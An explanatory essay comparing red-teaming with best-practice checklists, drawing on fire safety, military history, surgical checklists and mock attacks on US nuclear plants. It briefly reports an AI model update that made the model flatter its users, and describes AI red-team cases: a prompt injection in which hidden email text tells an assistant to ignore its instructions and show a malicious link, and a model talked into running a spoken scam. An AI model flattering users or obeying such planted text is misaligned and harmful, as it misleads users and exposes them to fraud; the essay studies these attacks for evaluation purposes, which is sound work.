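# Red-teaming for harms that best-practice checklists miss

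## What best-practice checklists and red-teaming are

In red-teaming, people assigned to think like an adversary or a critic search for ways a system or plan could cause harm or fail. The practice grew out of military war games, spread to computer security, and reached artificial intelligence (AI) in the late 2010s. The more common way to judge whether something is safe is to check that the organisation follows each item on a list of accepted practices. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

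### The list

Fire services recommend that a small block of flats have a smoke alarm on every floor, an extinguisher in each kitchen and self-closing fire doors. Each of these is a *best practice*, a way of working that a profession or industry recommends to everyone because it believes the practice has worked well. If the landlord's insurer lists them on a form with a box beside each, the form is a *checklist*, a fixed list of practices or tests that someone marks as met or not met. The building is in *compliance* once the landlord can honestly tick every box that applies.

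Now suppose a tenant charges an electric scooter overnight at the foot of the only staircase, and the battery catches fire. The alarms sound on every floor and the fire doors close, but nobody can get down. Everything on the form worked, but the insurer wrote it before people kept large lithium batteries in hallways, so it has no item for them. The fire is an *unlisted harm*, meaning a harm for which the checklist in use has no item. A visitor with an evening to work out how people in this building might die would have a fair chance of noticing the scooter, though she might miss it if she spent the whole evening on the boiler.

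The form is still useful. It is cheap, and two inspectors who use it should reach the same result, so a landlord with forty buildings can compare them. Even red-teaming specialists use checklists where they fit. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory with a long-standing red team, explains in its fact sheet *Assessment Choices* that it has written compliance-based methods for well-defined systems that exist in large numbers, and has trained other people to apply them. It recommends a red team for custom or critical systems that face capable, adaptive adversaries.

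### Playing the enemy and questioning the plan

In the narrow sense, a red team imitates an enemy. *Red Teaming and Network Security*, the NDSS Symposium's summary of a panel held in 2000 (posted in 2017), states the premise that analysts who model an adversary's behaviour can find weaknesses in an information system that might otherwise go undetected.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Microsoft's AI red team. An assistant built on a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends the user an email with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and display a malicious link. This can work because language models often fail to separate the instructions they should follow from the material they are only supposed to read. To plan such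 a test, the team needs a *threat model*, a statement of who or what could cause harm, by what means and under what conditions. Here, those are the scammer, the hidden text, and an assistant that reads mail from strangers. Microsoft's team also plays people with no hostile intent, such as a user in distress who asks a chatbot for advice, so even the narrow sense of red-teaming isn't strictly limited to simulating attackers.

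In the broad sense, a red team is any group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own thinking. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, took this view in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The board included stand-ins for an adversary, devil's advocates, and outside advisers whose judgment does not depend on the organisation's normal processes. Its example of a devil's advocate is a committee on ballistic missile threats that Donald Rumsfeld chaired in 1998. The committee examined the same data as the intelligence agencies, worked out other paths that adversaries might take, and reached different conclusions about the threat. Israeli intelligence set up a standing unit for this kind of dissent after the surprise attack of 1973.

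A red team that plays the enemy takes the plan as given and tries to defeat it, while one that acts as devil's advocate can also report that the plan is a bad idea even if there is no enemy. With a hospital chatbot, the first team would try to make it give dangerous advice, and the second could also ask whether the hospital needs a chatbot.

### From war games to chatbots

War games used red and blue for opposing sides before the term "red team" existed. In the tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, and in the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the government, the red side played the Soviet Union.

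Other navies and armies had been doing much the same thing without the name. One of the Defense Science Board's historical cases is the war games the Japanese navy held in May 1942 to test its plan for Midway. During the games, somebody asked how the main carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank. The answer was vague, the planners made no preparations, and enemy carriers did appear there at Midway. The board counts this as a failed red team, which seems right, although somebody did ask the right question.

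Computer-security teams adopted the method next. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency used red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems. Sandia's computer-security team began in 1996. Its leader, Ruth Duggan, later said in the laboratory's news release *Keep telling yourself* that the team had examined corporate and government systems and found "specific weaknesses in every system."

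Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, mostly to look for conventional security flaws and for ways to fool the machine-learning models of the time. The term reached the wider public in August 2023, when the White House co-hosted a contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants typed prompts to complete challenges such as getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a (fake) credit card number. CSET reports that some experts consider such "prompt hacking" closer to stress-testing software than to red-teaming in computer security, which aims to emulate a real attack on a network or a building.

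### Audits, penetration tests and benchmarks

People confuse several other kinds of test with red-teaming. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what the organiser specifies before the work starts.

An *audit* is a check of a system or organisation against stated criteria. The organiser fixes the criteria, and both sides know beforehand what counts as a pass. A compliance check of the fire-safety form is a small audit. Sandia advises customers to buy an audit if they want to know whether their systems and policies are adequate "from a compliance or standards perspective".

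In a *penetration test*, the client names a computer system and hired experts try to break into it by whatever route works, to find out whether someone can get in and how. A red team starts with an adversary and what that adversary wants. If the target is a payroll server, penetration testers have done their job once they reach it. A red team that models a thief may conclude that the thief would never bother with the server, because phoning the payroll clerk is easier.

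A *benchmark* is a set of test questions or tasks, fixed by its organiser and scored the same way for every system. This makes it possible to rank twenty models in a table, but it also limits what a benchmark can find. Bullwinkel and colleagues make "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" one of their eight lessons because benchmark datasets measure "preexisting notions of harm". When models became more persuasive, Microsoft's team wondered how a criminal could use that ability. The team talked a language model into accepting a scammer's objective, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The result was a working demonstration of a scam that can hold a spoken conversation with its victim. One such demonstration is enough to show that a red team can test for harms that a dataset of written questions does not, but case studies that a company picks from its own work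 cannot show how often this happens. The paper treats the two methods as complementary, since a harm that a red team finds can become a question in the next benchmark.

In red-teaming, the organiser sets the budget and deadline, decides what access the team gets, and usually picks a threat model. The organiser leaves open which harms the team might find and how it finds them.

In practice, the distinction between checklists and red-teaming is less clear than this suggests. Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Teaming Quick Reference Sheet* (2017) lists eight types of red-teaming, including penetration testing and benchmarking. In a fact sheet, Sandia also complains of providers whose red-teaming differs little from a checklist-based penetration test or audit, though it was offering its own services there and so had a reason to draw the line sharply.

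In AI, automation has blurred the line further. Many teams now run large numbers of attacks by program and report an *attack success rate*, the share of the team's goals that a *judge* counts as achieved. The judge is the person or program that decides whether an output is harmful. Its decisions matter most for *contested harms*, where reasonable people disagree about whether, or when, something is a harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on when such rates are fit to compare, notes that the more automated methods blur red-teaming into safety benchmarking. A company that runs the same five hundred attacks on each new model is running a benchmark, even if it calls the exercise red-teaming. Such a benchmark is useful, but it cannot find a harm that nobody thought of when writing the attacks.

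### Why a red team should not look like an inspection

Bradley Wood and Ruth Duggan of Sandia insisted that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one risks reducing the information people share about possible vulnerabilities, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a Carnegie Mellon University survey of the field by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues. Wood and Duggan's *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts* (1999) describes their process and its use on five information-technology research projects.

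An engineer facing an auditor knows that the auditor may record any weakness she mentions as a failure, so it is sensible for her to answer only what the auditor asks. But she also knows which part of the system her colleagues wrote in a hurry, and a red team with three weeks wants to hear about that part at the start. Wood and Duggan add in their abstract that red-teaming is most useful while a system is still in development, when designers can readily change it. The designers' candour is also most useful at that stage.

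The Defense Science Board reached a similar view in a military context. It wanted red teams to interact closely with the people they challenge, so that those people come away with better solutions. It included the sentence "Red teams are not an oversight function" in a memorandum it drafted for the Secretary of Defense to sign.

A red team that keeps its findings private so that engineers will keep talking to it has little to show outsiders. The Sandia and Pentagon authors had less reason to worry about this than a regulator does. A regulator who requires a company to red-team wants evidence about that company, which means something like an audit. Much of the trouble with the term "red-teaming" in AI policy comes from this conflict between candor and disclosure.

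### An unsettled word

The best-known official definition comes from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", and adds that the developers often take part and that the testing often happens under controlled conditions. According to the order, dedicated teams "most often" do this testing, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse.

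In *AI hacking in the White House's executive order*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the words "most often" allow for red-teaming without any adversarial attacks, which makes the definition broader than the usual one in security. Read literally, it would include most careful testing.

Feffer and colleagues called the definition "strikingly vague" and listed what it leaves open:

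- Which kinds of behaviour, limitation and risk should the exercise catch?
- How should organisers structure it to have the best chance of finding them?
- Who besides the developers should take part, and with what resources?
- How should the team document and report the risks it identifies, and who manages them afterwards?
- Is red-teaming enough by itself to judge a system's safety, and if it isn't, what else belongs beside it?

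President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). That July, Majumdar and colleagues still offered a working definition of AI red-teaming that follows the order's first sentence almost phrase by phrase. They argue that the field has lost sight of red-teaming's original purpose, which was to think critically about a whole project, starting with the decision to build it, and that the practice has narrowed to looking for flaws in finished models.

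The practice of red-teaming is as loose as its definition. Feffer and colleagues looked at six public red-teaming exercises on AI systems, including OpenAI's on GPT-4 and the DEF CON contest. Some were a single round of testing, while others used early results to decide what to test next. One concerned risks to national security, but most had a threat model hardly more specific than "harmful" behaviour. Depending on the exercise, the testers were hand-picked experts with few limits on their time, crowdworkers or conference visitors with limited time, or other language models. Because a developer can describe any of these exercises as red-teaming, readers learn very little from a statement that a system was red-teamed. Partly for this reason, Feffer and colleagues warn that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

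Practitioners also describe red-teaming differently. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at outsourcing firms described their job as adversarial simulation to detect technical risks, while a risk-management expert described it as testing in advance so that the AI does not output harmful content. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which proposes red-teaming by the public, concedes that the practice "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". It infers from what teams do that their main aim is coverage, meaning a view of all the harms a system could produce, and notes that they use taxonomies of risk to organise the search. A taxonomy is also a list, so a team that never looks outside its taxonomy is closer to following a checklist.

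So the word alone guarantees little, and what matters is whether somebody looked for harms that the list leaves out. If the visitor in the block of flats reports the scooter, the landlord has to decide whether one alarming possibility outweighs a checklist with every item ticked. If she reports nothing, the exercise has a *clean result*, meaning that it found no serious harm. The worth of that result depends on her *detection probability*, the chance that she would have found the scooter if it were there. The same two cases arise for an AI model that has passed every test its developer and its regulator could name. What could a red team still find in such a model, and how much should the team's result count?

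## Why following best practice can leave serious harm undetected

A red team is worth paying for only if an organisation can follow best practice in full and still have something serious for the team to find. The writers who have argued that it can mostly study management and government, not safety, and they rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from their work, it has six premises:

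1. People call a practice "best" because successful organisations used it, often without looking at organisations that used it and failed.
2. The authors of checklists work from past failures, so their lists cover known hazards.
3. A practice that worked in one setting may not work in another.
4. Inspectors check items one at a time, but harm can come from a combination of things that each pass.
5. Once somebody rewards compliance, evidence of compliance takes the place of evidence of safety.
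6. Organisations that use the same list share its gaps.

Therefore an organisation can tick every box and still be about to hurt people.

The example of the scooter at the foot of the staircase is enough to prove such a weak conclusion. Anyone deciding whether to hire a red team also needs to know how much reassurance a passed checklist should give, and where it gives none. The premises differ a good deal in how much they help answer this and in how well supported they are.

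### How a practice gets called best

A best-selling author once claimed that Pixar and other creative companies put their toilets in the middle of the building so that people from different departments would run into each other. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Best Practices Often Fall Short* uses this claim to warn against crediting a company's success to its most visible habits. According to the article, many analysts think Pixar owes more to the frank criticism that colleagues give each other's unfinished work. Nobody in the story checked whether less creative companies also had toilets in the middle of the building.

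Leaving out failures does the most damage when a practice can produce either large gains or large losses. Research cited in the same article found that chief executives who receive more of their pay in stock options invest more aggressively, which leads to bigger gains and bigger losses. Someone who interviewed only the executives whose investments succeeded would recommend stock options to every board. This mistake is worse in safety work, where the omitted failures are accidents.

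Bretschneider, Marc-Aurele and Wu (2005) argue in *Best practices research* that before calling a practice best, a researcher must identify an action, link it to an outcome, and compare that outcome with what the alternatives produce. The comparison has to be complete, covering every relevant alternative and not just a few admired cases. The organisations also have to be comparable. If the hospitals that use a certain form are richer than the rest, their better results may come from the money.

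They also review statistical methods for the job. An ordinary regression estimates how a practice relates to average performance, whereas "best" is a claim about the top of the range. Quantile regression can estimate the relation at, say, the ninetieth percentile, and data envelopment analysis compares each organisation with those that get the most output from similar inputs. (For safety, one would want to look at the other end of the range. A practice can improve the best tenth of hospitals and do nothing for the worst.)

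Few recommendations come near this standard. Druery, McCormack and Murphy (2013), in *Are Best Practices Really Best?*, reviewed 113 library studies papers with "best practice" in the title and found that 94 never defined the term. Eighteen papers were based on opinion, 19 on what the author's own library did, and 16 on surveys, interviews or other empirical research. One of the surveys asked library partnerships chosen for their "viability, track record and longevity" what had helped them, so it could not show whether failed partnerships had done the same things. Other papers treated common practices as best practices.

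These percentages come from papers about libraries and should not be applied to high-risk fields such as aviation. Another 34 of the papers combined several approaches, so the share with some data behind it is probably higher than 16 in 113. But researchers in other fields make much the same complaint. Urban (2018), in *Possibilities and limits of adopting successful managerial approaches*, notes that advisers usually recommend management practices without analysing in detail why they supposedly succeeded. *Best Practice Research and Postbureaucratic Reform* describes such research in public management as "theoretically self-validating", and Veselý (2011), in *Theory and Methodology of Best Practice Research*, found no agreement on the best way to do this research.

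Eugene Bardach, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, raises an objection that matters more for safety. In *The Extrapolation Problem* (2004), he accepts that a practice may have worked where it started, but argues that collections of best practices rarely state vulnerabilities explicitly, and that someone who studies only one or a few sites learns too little about how the practice can fail. He suggests visiting places where it went badly.

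Bardach's own example shows how easily people skip that step. His school at Berkeley considered copying an exercise from Harvard and Michigan, in which students drop their other courses and work in teams on one large policy problem. The Berkeley faculty accepted that the exercise worked because they thought their colleagues there would be unlikely to have kept it otherwise, and because students said they enjoyed it. Bardach admits that harder evidence would have been desirable.

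The premise is therefore true of much advice called best practice, but false of practices that have been properly tested. The MIT Sloan article itself cites research on thousands of organisations in several countries, which found that setting targets, rewarding performance and monitoring work all raise productivity and make bankruptcy less likely. Medicine tests practices in randomised trials. A practice with poor evidence behind it may also be useless rather than harmful. So the premise gives a reason to doubt that a ticked item protects anyone, but it does not show that a harm is present and unnoticed.

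### Hazards that somebody already knew about

Surgical teams count sponges because surgeons have left them inside patients. Most safety checklists grow this way, one accident at a time, so they are only as current as the last accident they reflect.

The *Titanic* exceeded the British lifeboat requirement, yet its boats had room for only about half of the people on board. The rules dated from 1894 and were sensible enough for the ships that existed then. Their highest category covered ships of 10,000 tons and over, which had to carry sixteen boats. The *Titanic* measured more than 46,000 tons and carried twenty.

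The insurer can and should add scooters to the form after the first fire; building codes have saved a great many lives this way. But the change comes too late for the people who were in the first building. It also depends on someone revising the list, and people can go on admiring practices that have been abandoned. Löffler (2000), in *Best-practice cases reconsidered from an international perspective*, observes that other governments still admired New Zealand's radical public-sector reforms after New Zealand had quietly dropped many of them. As a simple remedy, she mentions the British government's Charter Mark, an award for good public services that expired after three years.

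A better reply is that checklists need not come only from accidents. Bardach thinks theory and imagination can fill in where data on failure are lacking, and engineers do write down hazards that have never hurt anybody. The usual premise, that a checklist covers only hazards that have already caused accidents, is therefore too strong. A checklist covers only the hazards somebody had thought of by the time it was finished. This weaker premise is hard to deny, and the argument depends on it more than on any other. It matters most where what is being inspected changes faster than the checklist.

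### Settings that differ

Michael Quinn Patton, who writes textbooks on how to evaluate public programmes, objects to calling any practice "best". In BetterEvaluation's *Impact Evaluation*, an extract from one of those textbooks, he calls the label "a marketing ploy, not a scientific conclusion". The label implies that one way of doing something is best regardless of context, and Patton thinks context always matters. He would rather ask what works for whom, with what results, and under what conditions.

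In an invented example from Bardach, Lincoln County makes owners of homes in a brush-fire danger zone pay a special charge for clearing vegetation and educating the public, and the scheme is a great success. Jackson County copies it correctly, but the owners there protest that the county owes them fire protection for free. The commissioners take offence and refuse on principle to provide extra service to "those rich, selfish newcomers", so the extra work never happens and the county gets no additional protection.

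McDonald's, for example, is known for giving franchisees no exclusive territory, and many new franchise companies copied the policy. The MIT Sloan article cites research that found the policy makes a new franchiser more likely to fail, since people are reluctant to buy a licence if another branch can open nearby. An established company can open its own outlets when franchisees stay away, but a new one can't. McDonald's itself granted exclusive territories when it was young, so the new companies copied a policy that it hadn't used at their stage.

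Patton overstates the point, though. If context always mattered, people couldn't learn from each other's experience, but they do. Bardach suggests looking for the mechanism that makes a practice work. Someone who knows which ingredient of aspirin relieves pain can look for it in local plants that nobody has used for headaches. Counting sponges should work in any country where surgeons use sponges, because everyone understands why it works. Bardach also recalls hearing that no good result from Minnesota could apply elsewhere, because the state was full of "good-government types" of Scandinavian descent. He saw some merit in the warning but still thought Minnesota's results were worth considering.

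A practice works poorly in a new setting when the checklist gives the action without the reason for it, or when what made the practice work no longer holds there. For example, an AI developer may thoroughly test what a chatbot tells the person typing. Those tests reveal very little about how the same model behaves once somebody connects it to a mailbox, where it reads text from strangers, as in the email scam that Microsoft's red team described.

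### Parts that pass and a whole that fails

Patton asks readers to imagine that engineers take the best fuel injection system, transmission, suspension and so on from different makes of car and bolt them together. The result would not be a working car, because designers made each part to fit the others in its own model.

Anyone would notice that failure at once, so it is a poor model of hidden harm. For a better one, suppose the block of flats' insurer has a second form, on burglary, which recommends bars on the ground-floor windows. The landlord fits them. The fire inspector passes the alarms and doors, and the burglary inspector passes the bars. When the scooter burns in the hall, the family on the ground floor hears the alarm in good time, but the bars stop them from getting out of the window.

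Patton quotes the psychologist Gary Klein, who points out that controlled medical studies usually vary one thing at a time, while many patients have several illnesses. A treatment protocol that suits diabetes may be wrong for a diabetic with asthma. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew. It said that changes that had each looked beneficial may together have made the model flatter its users.

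A 19-item checklist contains 171 pairs and 969 groups of three, so checking every combination is impractical. But almost all of these combinations are harmless, and a competent person who walks through the building can often see the few that aren't. An inspector who only goes down the list can miss serious harm. This is less likely with an experienced inspector who uses the list as a reminder and also watches for problems that aren't on it, as many do.

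Michael Power, an accounting scholar, makes a similar point about whole companies in *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009). The paper criticises "enterprise risk management", in which a company identifies its risks, decides how much risk it will accept, and sets up controls to stay below that level. Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management*, a review that quotes the paper at length, compares the idea to a thermostat. Power objects that such systems embed controls in each entity and cannot represent the connections between entities. A bank may have every control in order while its solvency depends on another bank it has never examined.

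### When the tick is what pays

Power's main complaint is about how all this checking affects the people who do it. Rule-based compliance keeps operational staff busy every day with evidence, audit trails and ticked boxes, yet he calls it "a cognitively comfortable world". Staff can look inward at routine controls and feel that their work conforms to accepted principles, and he suggests that the whole structure serves as "a defence against anxiety". Imagining what else might go wrong is uncomfortable and produces no paperwork that an auditor can use, so it is the first thing people drop when they are short of time.

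In Power's account, everyone may be honest and hard-working, but the organisation focuses on what it can document and then takes the amount of effort as a sign that it has managed its risks.

Outsiders help keep the arrangement going by rewarding what they can see. Löffler notes that assessments of hospitals still concentrate on average waiting times, which are easy to measure, although patients care more about privacy, nursing and food. The word "best" also discourages questions. In *Obsessed with "Best Practice"*, a newsletter for public managers, Behn (2006) imagines an International Center for Best Practice, where Nobel laureates meet each year to authenticate a few practices. A manager who has adopted one of these can reassure herself and everyone else, and nobody wants to look foolish by suggesting that something else might be better.

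Power's argument is plausible but theoretical, because he interprets how organisations behave without measuring how often safety suffers. Rewarding compliance can also improve safety. A landlord who fits smoke alarms only for the insurance discount has still fitted them. Problems start when meeting a requirement on paper becomes much easier than meeting it in practice, and outsiders can't tell which has happened.

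### One list for everybody

Many Bordeaux wineries now follow consultants' advice to inject small doses of oxygen into wine as it ferments. According to the MIT Sloan article, this improves the wine at most of these wineries but also makes the wines taste more alike. Similar-tasting wine is tolerable, but if the wineries had all adopted the same safety procedure, any hazard it missed would be present in every cellar.

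Sharing a list makes hospitals more likely to fail together, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose that any one list has a one-in-five chance of omitting a certain deadly hazard. If ten hospitals each write their own list, and the omissions are independent, the chance that all ten miss the hazard is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they share one list, the chance is one in five. The average number of exposed hospitals is two in both cases, so sharing doesn't make the typical hospital less safe. But with separate lists, there would almost certainly be a nearby hospital that did things differently and had a better record, which might lead someone to ask why.

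Löffler worries about losing this kind of comparison. She argues that once a best practice becomes a recognised standard, people are unlikely to find out about approaches that work better. Klein adds that legal pressure can have the same effect in medicine. If doctors risk a lawsuit whenever they depart from best practice and the patient does badly, few will try anything else.

However, the ten hospitals' own lists would not be truly independent, since their staff read the same textbooks. A shared list can also draw on the experience of all ten, so it should omit less than any one hospital's own list. When somebody finds a gap, one correction fixes it at all ten hospitals. These are fair reasons to keep the common list and pay a few people to look for what it leaves out.

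### The surgical checklist

The strongest evidence for checklists comes from operating theatres. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Someone confirms who the patient is and where the surgeon will operate, the team members introduce themselves, and a nurse confirms the count of sponges and needles.

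In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) report introducing the checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it, all aged 16 or older and having operations other than heart surgery. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. If the checklist caused the whole difference, it prevented about one death for every 140 operations, and using it took only a few minutes and a sheet of paper. Very few safety measures, including red-teaming, have been shown to achieve a comparable result.

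In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used health records from 101 hospitals that had adopted surgical checklists. Ontario was requiring hospitals to report publicly on their checklist use at the time. The study compared the three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months after, adjusting for differences between the patients.

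| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths before / after | 1.5% / 0.8% | 0.71% / 0.65% |
| Complications before / after | 11.0% / 7.0% | 3.86% / 3.82% |

Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant. For deaths, the odds ratio was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a fall of about 20% in the odds of dying to a rise of about 3%, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

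Several things could explain the difference, and the two studies can't settle which of them did:

- The 2009 study had no comparison hospitals. Something else may have improved over the same months, and the staff knew that researchers were watching them.
- Ontario's death rate was already less than half as high as the other group's, which left less to prevent. Many of its teams may have been doing most of the items anyway.
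- The eight hospitals had local leaders who wanted the checklist to work and trained people to use it, while many in Ontario adopted it because the province expected them to.
- Three months may be too short a time for surgical teams to change how they work.

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published alongside the Ontario study that the checklist had probably failed because teams were not actually using it. The hospitals had reported near-perfect compliance. In the 2009 study, which tracked six safety steps, teams completed all six in 34.2% of operations before the checklist and in 56.7% after it. Those figures measure whether the steps were done, while Ontario's measure whether the form was used. Still, if a motivated pilot hospital completes the steps only a little over half the time, it's reasonable to suspect that some of Ontario's ticked forms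 are poor evidence that the steps were done. If Leape is right, Ontario is the best real-world illustration of what Power describes.

The surgical checklist also weakens the critics' case, though they tend to overlook this. Before the first cut, the surgeon has to tell the team about any critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthetist has to raise any concerns about this particular patient. Both items make people stop and ask what could go wrong today, without naming a hazard. This is a small part of a red team's job, and people who know the case do it in under a minute. A list can therefore prompt a search for unlisted harm, if the people in the room take the question seriously.

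### How much a passed checklist should count

A passed checklist is evidence about the hazards on the list, in settings like those the checklist was written for, provided people actually did what they ticked off. That can be very good news, but it is not evidence about the rest of the danger.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a block of flats has a yearly risk of a fatal fire of 3 in 1,000 from causes on the insurer's form and 1 in 1,000 from other causes. If the landlord complies in full and the listed risk falls to 0.5 in 1,000, the total falls from 4 to 1.5 in 1,000. The tenants are much safer, so advising the landlord to ignore the form would be dangerous. However, unlisted causes now make up two-thirds of the risk, up from a quarter. Going through the form again can't reduce the risk much further, but looking for other hazards like the scooter might.

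Passing the checklist is often evidence about the landlord as well as the building, since a person who tests the alarms every month would probably also move a scooter out of the hall. This is a good reason to give a compliant organisation some credit beyond the items themselves. The evidence is strongest when there is no reward for completing the checklist. Once a discount, licence or contract depends on it, careless landlords have as much reason to complete it as careful ones, so it no longer helps distinguish between them.

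None of this shows how much of a real organisation's risk is missing from its checklists, and more compliance records would not show it either. Finding out requires someone to look for those risks directly, as security testers do when they try to break into sites that have passed inspection.

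## What happened when compliant organisations were attacked on purpose

Suppose a tester visits the block of flats and shows that a fire on the stairs would kill the family on the top floor. If their alarm has a dead battery, the landlord failed to follow the form and somebody ticked a box they shouldn't have, which a more suspicious inspector could have found for less money. If the alarm works and the scooter is the danger, the form has a gap. In both cases, a fire would have killed people in a building that passed inspection, but only the second case shows that following best practice can leave serious harm undetected.

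Several governments have paid people to attack organisations that were supposed to be following the rules. Most of the published results don't separate failures to follow the rules from failures that happened despite following them. The clearest evidence of a gap between compliance and security comes from the best-documented series of these attacks, at American nuclear power plants.

### Mock terrorists at nuclear plants

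Since 1977, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required every commercial nuclear plant to have a security plan that protects it against a "design basis threat". This is a confidential description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their number, training, weapons and tactics. A plant can't operate until the NRC has approved its plan.

In 1991, the NRC began testing whether the plans worked through its Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation programme. In each test, mock attackers raided a plant and its guards tried to stop them. The attackers won if they reached and pretended to destroy enough safety equipment that its loss would damage the reactor core. By September 2001 the NRC had tested all 68 plant sites, 12 of them twice, so a choice of weak plants cannot explain the results.

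GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), a review by the US Congress's auditing office, examined the reports on all 80 tests. Each test could include several mock attacks, and the review counted the plants that lost at least one of them.

| Defences during the test | Tests | Attackers won at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the security plan required | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As the security plan required | 35 | 19 (54%) |
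| All tests | 80 | 29 (36%) |

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the NRC, gives a higher figure. He writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that the NRC had tested 57 plants by 1998, and 27 of them (47%) had lost. He and GAO probably counted differently, because otherwise the attackers would have won only two of the remaining 23 tests, a sudden improvement that neither mentions. It seems safe to say that between a third and a half of the plants lost.

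The NRC gave plants up to 12 months' notice of a test so that they could arrange a second team of guards to protect the plant while the first team took part. Many plants also used the time to add guards, fences and defensive positions. One NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 tests used more guards than the plan called for, 80% more on average, although the written reports recorded only 11 such cases. If he was right, at most 28 of the 80 tests used the planned number of guards, and at least seven of the 35 tests in the table's second row belong in the first row, so the 54% is a rough figure.

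The commissioners who run the NRC were also unhappy about this. In *Staff Requirements*, a memo from the commission's secretary, Vietti-Cook (1999) asked why the tests had allowed security "well above the licensing commitments" without at least checking whether the minimum was adequate. The staff replied in *Rulemaking Plan, Physical Security Requirements for Exercising Power Reactor Licensees' Capability* (Travers, 1999) that plants had argued that other armed employees, such as vehicle escorts, were always on site and would join the fight. The staff had found this reasonable at first, but less so as plants reduced the number of armed people in those jobs.

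### How fair the fight was

Meserve (2002), then the NRC's chairman, told Congress in *Nuclear Power Plant Security* that the attackers knew the plant's layout, the equipment they needed to destroy, and how the guards planned to defend it. This gave the attackers a large advantage, because a real gang would need an insider to learn all that.

The attackers also had serious handicaps. According to GAO, the plants usually supplied them from their own off-duty guards and managers. The guards had trained only to defend a plant, the managers had little or no training, and some of them had an interest in the defenders winning. (Lyman writes that the NRC supplied the attackers, but GAO worked from the test reports, so its account is probably better.) Most of the attackers carried rubber guns, so plant employees had to judge who had shot whom. In one exercise, the judges couldn't tell when anybody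 had fired.

The attackers didn't use everything in the threat model. The official in charge of the programme told GAO that he had left out some capabilities because the attackers would have won too often, and the NRC might then have closed the programme. No one played an employee actively helping the attackers, although the design basis threat includes one. These limits seem to have hurt the attackers more than a good map helped them, but nobody has measured either effect.

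Meserve had a different objection to the failure rates. He said that the exercises "are not pass-fail exams", and that a weakness found in one doesn't necessarily mean that a credible attack could harm the public. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, argued more specifically that even if attackers damaged the core, the plant would contain the radiation. The NRC's staff agreed that "radiological sabotage" should mean something that threatens public health. The objection is fair. The attackers' victories show that guards failed to protect a reactor core in a simulation, which is serious, but they don't show that a real raid on a third or more of these plants would have caused a disaster like Chernobyl.

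### Whether the plants were following the rules

In 1999, when the NRC wanted to make mock attacks compulsory, its lawyers considered whether the plants that had lost such attacks were violating any rules. Every plant had an approved security plan, and the lawyers wrote, in the analysis attached to Travers's paper, that it was "difficult to identify any specific requirements" that the plants were breaking.

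When a test exposed a weakness, the NRC's staff treated an order to upgrade the approved plan as a new requirement, or "backfit". To impose a backfit, the agency normally has to show that the change would increase safety substantially and that the increase justifies the cost. In Vietti-Cook's memo, the commissioners asked why making a plant "meet its original licensing basis" should count as a backfit at all.

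Whether a plant that met every specific requirement but lost to the mock attackers was in breach depends on how one reads the regulation. It begins with a general objective, to provide "high assurance" that the plant poses no unreasonable risk to the public, and then lists specific requirements. The lawyers thought that one could read the general objective as binding in its own right, which would put such a plant in breach. But they expected the plants to argue that an approved plan was enough, and they advised against relying on the stricter reading alone.

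Under either reading in the legal dispute, a plant could meet every item that an inspector could check and still fail to achieve what the items were for. It could also go back to its old defences after the test, because the NRC could enforce only what was in the plan. The Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear sites, avoided this by requiring them to write any reinforcements for a mock attack into their permanent plans.

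The NRC (1999) announced in a press release that its new rule would require plants to strengthen their security wherever an exercise revealed a weakness. The staff estimated that regular drills and exercises would cost each site $50,000 to $75,000 a year, which is very little for a nuclear plant, but warned that the benefit might be hard to quantify.

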